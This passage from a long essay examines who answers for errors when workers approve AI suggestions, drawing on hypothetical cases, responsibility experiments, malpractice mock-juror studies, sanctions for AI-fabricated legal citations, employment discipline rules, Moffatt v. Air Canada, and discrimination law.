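Suppose first that Nina has 20 cases a day, or 24 minutes for each. The letter is one click away, she has learned to read bank statements, and if she rejects the recommendation, the payments continue. She doesn't open the file because she wants to leave early. She has the power to change the result, access to the information she needs, and control over what she does, so she is responsible. She also deserves blame, because the city and the family can fairly expect her to look. Not knowing about the letter doesn't excuse her, because she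 chose not to open the file. If she had read the letter and honestly misunderstood it, she would still be responsible for the decision but would deserve much less blame.

Now suppose Nina has 200 cases a day, or 144 seconds for each. The letter is in another computer system and takes five minutes to find. She needs a supervisor's consent to reject a recommendation, and the supervisor almost never gives it. Nina badly wants to get the decision right, but she fails the other conditions. She does not have time to learn about the payout, and few people could still concentrate by the 150th case. Sterz and colleagues would call her right to reject the recommendation a "pseudo-option", because it only seems to let her influence the result.

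The reasons that excuse Nina in the busy office also show that her review does not protect the family. If the city tells the public that a trained officer checks every decision, it is claiming that Nina has the time, information and authority that would make her responsible. If she lacks them, the city cannot fairly blame her or present her approval as a safeguard.

Real cases often fall between these two. Even in the busy office, Nina may know that about 2% of the tool's recommendations are wrong, or about four of her 200 cases each day. She then knows that she is approving mistakes, but not which ones. If she has told her manager and nothing has changed, she deserves little blame. If she had a safe way to report the problem and said nothing for a year, she deserves some blame for her silence, which is different from blame for failing to read one family's letter.

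Good intentions also depend partly on the employer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing a system badly, but suggests that motivating, satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. A bonus for speed could have the opposite effect on someone who started the job wanting to be careful.

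### Feeling responsible without a choice

People's own sense of responsibility seems to depend on some of the same conditions. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each situation began with a video, after which people had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some people, a simulated AI had greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving only four, two or one to choose from. In the first nine situations, the AI always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one. They then rated how strongly they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

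People with one selectable action made better and faster decisions in the first nine situations than those with more. They also felt much less responsible for the crash, rated their own part in causing it lower, and felt they had known less about it. Accuracy and felt responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four or six actions.

The number of actions had some effect on how responsible people thought the AI system was, but a far larger one on how responsible they thought they were themselves. The results section reports a significant difference in the system's ratings between people with one action and those with six (H = 11.35, p < 0.01), although the abstract states that judgements about the AI and its developer did not change between the groups. The abstract is correct about the developer. H is the statistic from a test that ranks everyone's ratings and compares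 the groups. Dividing it by one less than the number of people gives the share of the variation in ranks that the groups account for, which is about 4% for the system's responsibility and 36% for the person's own (H = 98.87).

The experiment may exaggerate the effect of choice. In the first nine situations, people with only one available action could hardly go wrong, while those with more could choose badly and crash the drone. Some of them may have felt more responsible at the end because they had already caused crashes, not because they had more choice in the last situation. The participants were also not drone experts, and nobody suffered any real consequences.

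People can also feel responsible without being responsible. No button could have saved the drone in the tenth situation, however many a person had. Since people felt about as responsible with two buttons as with six, a company could make its staff feel responsible by adding a useless second button. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices. They also note that decisions improved only when people had no meaningful choice, which raises the question of why a human should oversee the task at all.

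A doctor with a batch of denials to sign has about as little choice as someone who can select only one action, while a support agent can write any reply. These results suggest that the agent would feel more responsible for a wrong answer, and would have better reason to if they had time to check it.

### Whom other people blame

Recent surveys suggest that people do not automatically blame the worker. *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) reports a survey of 514 American workers in manufacturing, construction and similar industries. TRADESAFE, a company that sells workplace safety equipment, ran the survey in September 2026. Each respondent considered a safety procedure containing a mistake and was told, at random, that a person had written it, that an AI had drafted it and someone had reviewed it, or that an AI had drafted it without review.

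When an unreviewed AI draft led to a serious injury, 28% of respondents blamed the company's leaders, 28% blamed its safety department, and only 9% blamed the employee who had handled the document. The share blaming either the leaders or the safety department was 56% for the unreviewed draft, 49% for the human-written procedure and 39% for the reviewed draft. If each version went to about 170 people, the difference between 56% and 49% could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 56% and 39% probably is not.

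People seem to blame an organisation less when they hear that somebody reviewed the AI's work. An employer could therefore reduce its share of the blame, perhaps without meaning to, by appointing a reviewer, even one who had no time to read the work. In the same survey, 74% of company leaders said that someone independently reviewed AI-drafted safety documents, but only 23% of safety professionals agreed. Some of those leaders may sincerely believe that the reviews happen when their staff know they do not.

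Managers who approve AI output can also come to see the AI as accountable. In the preliminary paper *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources. They then ran an experiment in which managers reviewed and signed off five documents containing deliberate errors. Every manager received the same documents, but some were told that an "AI tool" had produced them, others that an "AI employee" or a human employee had. On average, the label made no significant difference.

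The label did matter to managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisational charts, who made up 23% of those surveyed. When the documents came from an "AI employee" instead of an "AI tool", these managers assigned about 9 percentage points less accountability to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. They also caught 16% fewer errors and were 44% more likely to ask for another review. This group contained at most about 290 people, divided among three labels, so the result needs repeating. But it suggests that an employer can weaken a reviewer's sense of responsibility just by calling the software an employee. One manager told the researchers that a mistake by the AI was "not on you as a human, it's on the technology", although the manager's company could discipline only a human for it.

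Surveys of who answers for AI within companies give widely varying results, according to *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, July 2026). In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), 28% of respondents said the board or executives were ultimately responsible, 18% named the chief information or technology officer, 13% named the head of information security, and 20% did not know. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) described similar uncertainty among managers in a Wharton study.

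In a July 2026 survey of more than 2,500 technology executives by the communications company 8x8, 52% held the chief information officer accountable for AI agents' errors (Kervin, 2026, *CIOs get the blame when AI agents get it wrong*, CIO Dive). 8x8's chief executive said that these officers often do not choose the vendors and cannot see all the tools in use. If he is right, senior people can also be blamed for systems they barely control, though they are usually better placed than a support agent to demand more control.

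These polls cover responsibility for a company's AI in general, so they do not show whom people would blame when a worker accepts one wrong suggestion. Experiments in which mock jurors judge whether a doctor should be liable come closer to that question. But even a survey on that exact question could not establish who deserves the blame.

### The case for holding the worker responsible

Many workers have duties that do not come from their employer. A nurse owes her patients care and an accountant owes clients competent work, whatever software their employers provide. A licence is a sign to the public that they can rely on its holder's judgement. A doctor who follows a colleague's bad advice without thinking is still responsible, and it is hard to see why advice from software should be a better excuse.

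Accepting a suggestion is also a choice. Without that choice, the tool's answer would have had no effect, and the worker was often the only person who could have checked that answer against the facts of the case. Some people refuse under heavy pressure, as Debby Day did when Cigna told her to work faster. If not knowing that a suggestion was wrong always excused workers, the least careful workers would be blamed least.

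The family that lost its housing benefit has a claim to an explanation from someone involved in the decision. If Nina points to the city, the city to the vendor and the vendor to the unpredictability of language models, the family gets no explanation. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) defend "strict moral answerability", the idea that a person can have a duty to answer for a harm without being at fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

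These arguments are strong when the worker had a real chance to check. In the quiet office, Nina cannot reasonably object to any of them. In the busy office, her professional duty cannot require her to read a letter she has no time to find, though it may require her to report that she can't do the job properly. Day's refusal was admirable, but it would be unfair to expect most people to risk their jobs over each doubtful case.

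The family's claim to an answer is a good reason to make Nina explain what she did, but an explanation is not an admission of guilt. The family could also seek an answer from someone else. Baum and colleagues write about AI agents that act on their own, where the person who must answer is the one who sets the rules before the agent starts work. Nina's tool only makes suggestions, but her manager had a similar chance to shape the work beforehand, when he set the caseload. The relatives of those who died on Flight 447 also wanted someone to answer for the crash, and they pursued the airline and the manufacturer.

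### Responsibility for the earlier decision

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he is still to blame for the crash because he chose to drink and drive. Philosophers call this tracing. A person who lacked control at the moment of harm can be responsible because of an earlier choice that took the control away. If Nina could not read a bank statement because she had skipped her training, her ignorance would trace back to her own choice. But if she cannot check because she has 144 seconds per case, the responsibility traces back to whoever set that limit and could have foreseen the result.

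Baum and colleagues describe a related condition from a theory called meaningful human control, which requires that at least one person who designs or operates a system understand what it can do and be in a position to take moral responsibility for it. Naming a worker as responsible does not satisfy this condition if the worker does not understand the system.

Responsibility can be hard to trace when no one person made the whole decision. The vendor's engineers may have known the error rate but not the caseload, while Nina's manager knew the caseload but not the error rate. Each could say that they could not have foreseen the harm with what they knew. Helen Nissenbaum, whose work Elish builds on, called this "the problem of many hands". The excuse is weak, though, when they could have learned the missing fact by asking a simple question. A manager who sets a limit of 144 seconds without asking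 how often the tool is wrong has made much the same choice as Nina when she leaves the file unopened, and his choice affects every family in the city.

Blaming managers and vendors need not let the worker off, though people sometimes resist it for that reason. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985) that one person's moral responsibility need not shrink when others share it. If two people together push a stranger into a river, neither is only half to blame. Compensation is different because the total is fixed. If the family is owed €3,000, three payers can each contribute €1,000.

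On this view, Nina is no less to blame in the quiet office if the vendor also knew about the fault and ignored it. She is less to blame in the busy office because she had less control and knowledge, and would be even if nobody else had done anything wrong. Similarly, an employer that proves a worker was careless has not shown that the caseload it set was reasonable. People who think several parties are each fully to blame cannot express that opinion in a survey where they must choose one culprit or divide 100 points of accountability.

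## What workers answer for before courts, professional bodies and employers

Courts, professional bodies and employers judge workers by different rules, so a worker can owe compensation without deserving blame, or lose a licence or a job without having harmed anyone. The worker's freedom to ignore the AI matters more under some of these rules than under others.

### When following or rejecting advice is negligent

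Someone harmed by a worker's decision would usually sue for negligence, which means causing harm through a lack of reasonable care. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists what the injured person generally has to prove under American law. They must show that the worker owed them a duty of care and breached it by being less careful than the law requires. They must also show that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that the two are closely enough connected, which often depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. Finally, they must have suffered a loss for which a court can award damages.

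The customer in the tax example could probably show that the wrong instruction led to her penalty. It is much less clear whether the support agent personally owed her a duty, or how careful a support agent has to be. Doctors plainly owe their patients a duty, so legal scholars have worked out the effect of AI advice mainly for doctors.

Most of these cases depend on the standard of care, the level of care that the law requires. For a doctor, this is roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would do with the resources available, and each side in an American trial usually calls experts to testify about what that would be. A patient harmed by a treatment has no claim if competent doctors would have chosen it too, even if it turns out to be the wrong choice.

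Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked through the possible outcomes for a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a much larger, non-standard one. The advice may be right or wrong for this patient, and the doctor may follow it or give the other dose.

| Advice and response | If the AI recommended standard care | If the AI recommended non-standard care |
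|---|---|---|
| Right, followed | No harm, so no liability | No harm, so no liability |
| Right, rejected | Harm, liability likely | Harm, liability unlikely |
| Wrong, followed | Harm, liability unlikely | Harm, liability likely |
| Wrong, rejected | No harm, so no liability | No harm, so no liability |

The patient is harmed in four of the eight cases. Whatever the AI advised, the doctor is probably liable in the two where they gave the non-standard dose and probably not liable in the two where they gave the standard dose. A doctor who wanted only to avoid lawsuits would therefore use the AI only to confirm standard care and ignore its other recommendations, including the unusual treatments that might help a patient most.

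The standard of care can change, however. If competent doctors came to rely on a particular AI system, following its non-standard advice could become acceptable practice, and a doctor who did so and harmed a patient would have a defence. Doctors would probably become liable for rejecting such advice only later, because American courts often protect doctors who follow a respectable minority of their profession, even when its methods are old. In focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, reported by Medical Economics (2025), most accepted that they remained ultimately responsible when using AI. They did not think AI was part of the standard of care yet, but many expected it to become so. Lawyers may face a similar change. According to the law firm Steptoe, a British legal taskforce warned in July 2026 that lawyers could become liable for declining to use AI at all.

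### How mock jurors judge doctors

Courts have decided few negligence cases about medical AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer ran an experiment in March 2020 based on the ovarian cancer example. They recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each participant read one of four versions, in which the AI recommended either the standard dose (900 mg every three weeks) or a non-standard one (4,500 mg), and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

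In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants and extended it to Germany. German courts rely heavily on experts they appoint, so the researchers included 248 German doctors as well as members of the German public. Higher ratings suggest a lower risk of liability.

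| What the doctor did | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give standard care | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted advice to give non-standard care | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give non-standard care | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected advice to give standard care | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

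(The article prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

The AI's advice mattered to these participants, although by Price and colleagues' analysis it should not have. In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had recommended the non-standard dose. The AI's recommendation raised the score by the same 1.22 points for a doctor who gave the non-standard dose. Giving standard care raised the score by only 0.68 points, whether or not the doctor had followed the AI, so following the AI protected the doctor nearly twice as much as giving standard care.

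The same calculation for Americans in 2023 gives 0.42 points for following the AI and 0.29 for standard care. Tacconelli and colleagues describe their results as a replication, and the order of the four ratings is the same, but the effects are less than half as large. The wording of the question had changed slightly, so the difference may not reflect a change in public opinion. In all three of the newer samples, people judged accepting and rejecting non-standard advice about equally reasonable. The doctor who rejected advice to give standard care always received the lowest rating.

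The treatment always did harm, so the AI's advice was right whenever a doctor rejected it and wrong whenever a doctor accepted it. Participants may have judged the doctors partly in hindsight. A doctor who ignored a correct warning looks worse than one who made the same mistake as the AI, even if both decisions were equally sensible at the time.

*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. When the lawsuit did not mention AI, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. That share was 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. A hospital that introduces an accurate AI may therefore weaken its radiologists'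 legal position when they wrongly disagree with it.

Telling participants how often the AI was wrong helped the radiologist. In the version where the AI had also missed the bleeding, some participants learned what share of the AI's all-clear results were wrong, and only a third of those participants sided with the patient. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise tend to think AI is perfect. A worker's lawyer would therefore want the vendor's error rates, which the worker may never have seen.

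In March 2026, the same research group published another study of the brain-bleed case, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist disagreed, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). All 282 participants read the same account except for the description of the radiologist's routine. Nearly 75% said the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist looked once before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards.

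The second radiologist was just as wrong, but had formed an independent opinion and then reconsidered it. That is good evidence of care, and looking at the scan before seeing the AI's suggestion may also reduce automation bias. But a second reading takes time, and the hospital usually decides whether radiologists have that time.

### Why following the AI can become the safe choice

Suppose a worker thinks there is a probability q that the AI's advice is right. Let R be the chance that the worker is held liable after rejecting right advice, and W the chance after following wrong advice. Rejecting the advice carries a risk of qR and following it a risk of (1 − q)W, so the worker is safer following whenever

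q > W / (W + R)

If following wrong advice and rejecting right advice carried equal risk for the worker, following would be safer whenever the advice was more likely right than wrong. But suppose the risk is 60% for rejecting right advice (R) and 20% for following wrong advice (W). Following is then safer whenever the advice has more than a 25% chance of being right, so a worker who is 70% sure that it is wrong is still safer following it. If both mistakes would do the same harm to the patient or customer, they would want the worker to reject it.

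Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, told Penn State that radiologists are pushed towards agreeing with AI because the penalty for mistakenly disagreeing is too heavy. Patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests, he said. A few needless scans may be acceptable when checking for a possible brain bleed, but for a harmless spot on the lung, the extra tests might do more damage than the occasional miss. Jurors see only the patient whose radiologist was wrong to disagree, not those who avoided a pointless test because their radiologist disagreed with the AI.

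This incentive adds to pressures from employers, such as naviHealth's target for agreement with its forecasts. The legal scholars Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau warned that if the law made following AI the norm, doctors might lose the skill to notice when the AI failed.

Real courts may not create as strong an incentive as the experiments do. The participants read short descriptions alone, without hearing experts or deliberating with other jurors, and they rated reasonableness rather than reaching a verdict. Most malpractice cases settle, although the verdict each side expects influences how much it will accept. The experiments also take the harm as given, while a real doctor can reduce the chance of any lawsuit by choosing the treatment more likely to work. Tobia and colleagues note that a doctor who is very confident that the AI is wrong should still reject its advice. But *How Much Can Potential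 Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) argues that liability is likely to affect how doctors respond to AI advice, and fear of a verdict can have that effect even if a court would never reach that verdict.

Workers also cannot assume that a jury will spare them because it blames the AI. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to divide fault for harms such as a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. At first, 36% assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person, and asked them to divide the fault again among the company that deployed it, the person who used it and the victim. Depending on the method of calculation, some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of these judgements. The users in the study were not employees following suggestions at work, but a worker who tells a jury that the AI was wrong takes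 a similar risk.

### Lawyers and invented citations

The clearest examples of personal accountability for AI errors come from lawyers who filed documents citing cases or quotations that a language model had made up. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments have a basis in law. Many state courts have a similar rule. The signing lawyer cannot pass this duty to the software or to a colleague.

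The signature rule, unlike negligence, does not require anyone to have suffered harm. It also leaves less room for argument about the standard of care, because anyone with a legal database can check in minutes whether a case exists. A lawyer usually has far more control and knowledge than a reviewer with 96 seconds per file and no access to the evidence.

The American Bar Association, the largest professional body for American lawyers, applied its model conduct rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. Lawyers must reasonably understand what their AI tools can and cannot do, though they need not become experts. They must check the output as closely as the tool and the task require, and correct any false statement they have made to a court. Lawyers who manage others must set clear policies on AI and make reasonable efforts, including training, to see that staff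 follow them. The opinion is only advisory, but most states base their conduct rules on the association's model.

Workers who use a specialised product still have a duty to check its output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. It also mentions a change to one state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that the authorities cited exist.

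*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill AI. The cases involve people representing themselves as well as lawyers. The database leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed, so it cannot show how common invented citations are.

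The penalties in 2026 varied widely:

- In June, a lawyer had to pay the Law Society of Ontario, the provincial regulator, C$31,150 in costs. An expert described this as the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).
- In August, a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings. It fined him and referred him to the state bar, Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reported.
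- In September, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over police testimony that ChatGPT had invented in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.
- In October, a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. She or he had already imposed sanctions that ended the case, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

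Dishonesty about an error can be a more serious offence than the error itself. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a federal government lawyer who told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake, without disclosing that an AI platform had produced the false quotations in it. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour and referred him for possible discipline.

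### When a supervisor signs and a junior checks

In January 2026, Richard Rollo, a lawyer at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger, filed a brief that he had revised with an AI search tool. According to Brinsa, he asked a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations, and signed the brief without checking them himself. The cases were real, but the brief contained invented quotations and false descriptions of the rulings. When the other side complained, Rollo filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions in place. In his first letter to the court, he blamed an oversight in the paralegal's check.

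Steptoe reported that in July the judge in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026) ordered the firm and one of its directors to explain why she should not sanction them. Rollo later accepted full responsibility, and the judge ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. His clients had won the underlying dispute in February, but this did not change what he had certified by signing.

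Rule 11 normally makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, but the judge excused this firm because of its precautions. Its policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training. Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and led training, so the judge saw no point in ordering him to take another course.

The result is fair to the junior staff. Rollo had the authority to delay the filing, the expertise to read the cases and the last chance to do so, while the paralegal had only part of the task. Whether the policy should have protected the firm is more debatable. Sparing firms that train their staff encourages training, but this policy failed with the person who was supposed to promote it. In the experiments on automation bias, telling people that checking was their duty did little to make them check.

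A later case suggests that judges also consider how much time a lawyer had. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. An employer can likewise find that a worker broke a rule and then consider how much time the worker had when deciding what should follow.

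### Discipline at work

Most workers who approve a wrong suggestion will explain themselves to a manager rather than a judge. Canadian HR Reporter's *'It was the AI, not me'* (2026) describes an IBM survey of 8,800 employees and 1,500 heads of human resources. Among the employees, 43% said they take the blame when AI goes wrong, and 41% of the heads of human resources believed that many employees might not feel safe challenging or overriding AI outputs.

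Vanessa Lapointe, an employment lawyer at the Canadian firm Borden Ladner Gervais, told Canadian HR Reporter that employers should treat AI like any other work tool. She considers discipline appropriate when a trained employee who knows the policy pastes an unreviewed answer into a client message and causes serious damage, or when someone knowingly puts confidential information into an AI tool. She distinguishes these cases from that of an employee who followed the policy, used judgement, double-checked and still made a mistake.

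Discipline for an AI error depends on what the employer did beforehand. Lapointe recommends a policy that specifies the approved tools, the information staff may enter, the human review required and the steps to take after an error. Without such a policy, she says, discipline is likely to be harder. After an error, the employer should investigate and hear the employee's explanation, rather than apply a fixed penalty to each kind of mistake.

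Whether the law requires any of this depends on the country. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss a worker without a good reason, unless the real reason is unlawful, such as discrimination. British employment tribunals, which decide unfair dismissal claims, use a test for misconduct from *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978). The employer must have genuinely believed that the employee was guilty, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation. Dismissal must also be a response that a reasonable employer could have chosen.

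A "review every output" policy would not be enough to make a dismissal fair if staff had no time to follow it. In the tax example, a manager investigating the agent's message should find out whether the agent knew the tool could give outdated rules, could open the current rule, and had time to do so while meeting the target for chats per hour. If any of these is untrue, the fault lies in how the work was organised rather than in the agent. If all three are true and the agent has ignored earlier warnings, dismissal is much easier to defend. Concealing an error or falsely recording a check could justify dismissal sooner, because more training would not solve the problem.

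The manager should also look at what other agents do. Suppose 50 agents all send customers the tool's tax answers without checking them, and one customer complains. Dismissing the agent who wrote to that customer would punish that agent for bad luck, since the other 49 took the same risk. Reviewing a random sample of the agents' messages would show whether this one had been unusually careless.

### Who has protection

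Doctors and lawyers have more to lose in court than support agents, but they also have more help. Many have insurance, either their own or their institution's, that pays for a defence and for compensation. They can call a colleague to testify that a competent professional would have made the same decision. A disciplinary tribunal is also usually separate from the employer who set the workload.

Support agents and clerks seldom face lawsuits. The customer may know only a first name, and is more likely to recover money from the employer, which is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work. But agents have no professional body to set an independent standard of reasonable care. The employer writes the standard, sets the pace that makes it easy or hard to meet, and decides whether the agent has met it. It can withhold a bonus or dismiss an agent without proof that a customer suffered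 harm, and many agents have no insurer to pay for a lawyer and no practical way to appeal.

Licensed professionals can face this kind of discipline too. Amber Lynch and Debby Day were both licensed when their employers put them on performance plans. A licensed employee who rejects the AI's suggestion to meet a professional duty may have to justify that to a manager, but following it to satisfy the manager may mean having to justify the decision later to a court or regulator.

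## What employers answer for

A customer who loses money because of a support agent's wrong answer can try to hold the company vicariously liable for the agent's fault or directly liable for its own. The company may be at fault for choosing an unsuitable tool, training staff poorly, setting an impossible workload or ignoring errors it knew about.

### When the worker did nothing wrong

In the tax example, suppose the agent sent the tool's outdated instruction without reading the current rule, which they could easily have opened. If a court considers that negligent, the employer is vicariously liable, and a policy requiring workers to review every suggestion is unlikely to protect the employer. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had told its drivers in writing not to obstruct rival buses. One driver obstructed a rival bus anyway and overturned it. The company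 had to pay because he was doing the work it employed him to do, even though it had forbidden his way of doing it.

An employer is vicariously liable only if the worker did something wrong. The employer could therefore even use the workload it set as a defence, by arguing that the worker acted reasonably because nobody with 96 seconds per case would have caught the mistake.

The same argument counts against the employer in a direct claim, because the employer set the pace. Courts have long accepted such claims about staffing. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), an 18-year-old football player lost part of his leg after a cast cut off the circulation. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the hospital, partly because the jury could find that it had too few trained nurses to notice the problem in time.

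A customer who makes a direct claim has to prove the employer's own negligence, but the employer holds most of the evidence, such as error reports, training records and earlier complaints. Lawyers therefore often argue both direct and vicarious liability until they have seen the documents. Both claims can succeed, for instance if an agent skimmed a message she had time to read and her employer had known for months that the tool was out of date. If the employer tested the tool sensibly and the agent checked its answer as carefully as anyone could expect, both claims fail. The customer then cannot recover the loss from the employer in negligence and would need a claim under a contract or consumer law, or against the vendor.

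### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows the direct route with no worker involved. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week, but the airline refused to pay the difference.

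Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The damages seem to be C$10 too low, because he added up the two ticket prices incorrectly.)

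The decision does not bind other courts, and the airline defended itself poorly. It gave no information about how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. Rivers did not say what the airline should have done differently. He seems to have inferred carelessness from the contradiction between the chatbot and the web page. A company with good testing records might persuade another court that it had been careful. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental development of the law, which had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools.

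Suppose an Air Canada employee had copied the same words from a suggestion tool and sent them to Moffatt. The airline would have owed the same duty of care, the message would have been just as misleading, and Moffatt would have lost the same amount. The airline would also have had a weaker argument against liability, since employers ordinarily answer for their employees' carelessness at work.

The difference is that the tribunal could also have considered the employee's conduct. An employee who had time to open the bereavement page but did not was probably careless, so the airline would have been vicariously liable even if it had tested the tool well. If the airline had told staff to trust the tool or given them no time to check it, the airline would have been mainly at fault. Unlike a chatbot, the employee might also have faced discipline.

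What Air Canada knew would matter whether a customer got the answer from the chatbot or from an employee using the same text. On 8 February 2023, an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. If another customer had received the same answer a month later, that customer could have shown that Air Canada knew about the error and had not corrected it.

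### Why a manager's approval is a weak defence

Employers also use suggestion tools to decide whom to hire or promote. Here the worker who receives the suggestion is a manager, and the person harmed is an applicant or another employee. Under American discrimination law, an employer can't count on the manager's approval to turn a biased recommendation into a lawful human decision, and this was true long before the current AI tools.

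Under the disparate impact rule, an employer can be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody meant to discriminate. The U.S. Supreme Court had applied the rule only to standardised requirements, such as written tests, until *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988). Clara Watson, a Black bank employee, had sought four promotions, and each time white supervisors using their own judgement had chosen a white candidate. The Court held that disparate impact could apply to such judgements too. Otherwise, it reasoned, an employer could protect a biased test from challenge by adding a brief interview and not treating the score as final. A manager's quick look at an AI's ranking before approving it is much like that interview.

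Simple arithmetic shows how little a light review changes. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the tool recommends 50% of the men and 30% of the women. The women's rate is 60% of the men's, and federal guidelines generally treat anything below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. If a manager reverses a share r of the recommendations at random, the men's rate stays at 50% and the women's becomes

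0.3(1 − r) + 0.7r = 0.3 + 0.4r

If the manager reverses 5% of recommendations, the women's rate is 32%, or 64% of the men's. The manager would have to reverse a quarter of all recommendations for the ratio to reach 80%.

A human step can still make a claim harder to prove. Four justices in *Watson* warned that when an employer mixes judgement with fixed rules, applicants may struggle to identify which practice caused a disparity. In 1991, Congress reduced this problem by letting courts treat the whole process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated. President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate impact cases low priority, but the order did not change the statute, and applicants can still sue.

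California's new rules on how its discrimination law applies to AI took effect on 1 October 2025, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). They cover any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit, such as a job, a promotion or continued employment. They therefore cover a tool that only ranks applicants for a manager. Spreadsheets, calculators and similar software are exempt as long as they do not make the decision.

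The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) forbids employers to use a system that discriminates, subject to any available defence, and makes no exception for recommendations that a person approved. An employer can defend a tool that has an adverse impact by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Courts can also consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and how the employer responded to the results. Continuing to use a tool after finding a disparity would weaken the employer's defence, and failing to test for one might also weaken it.

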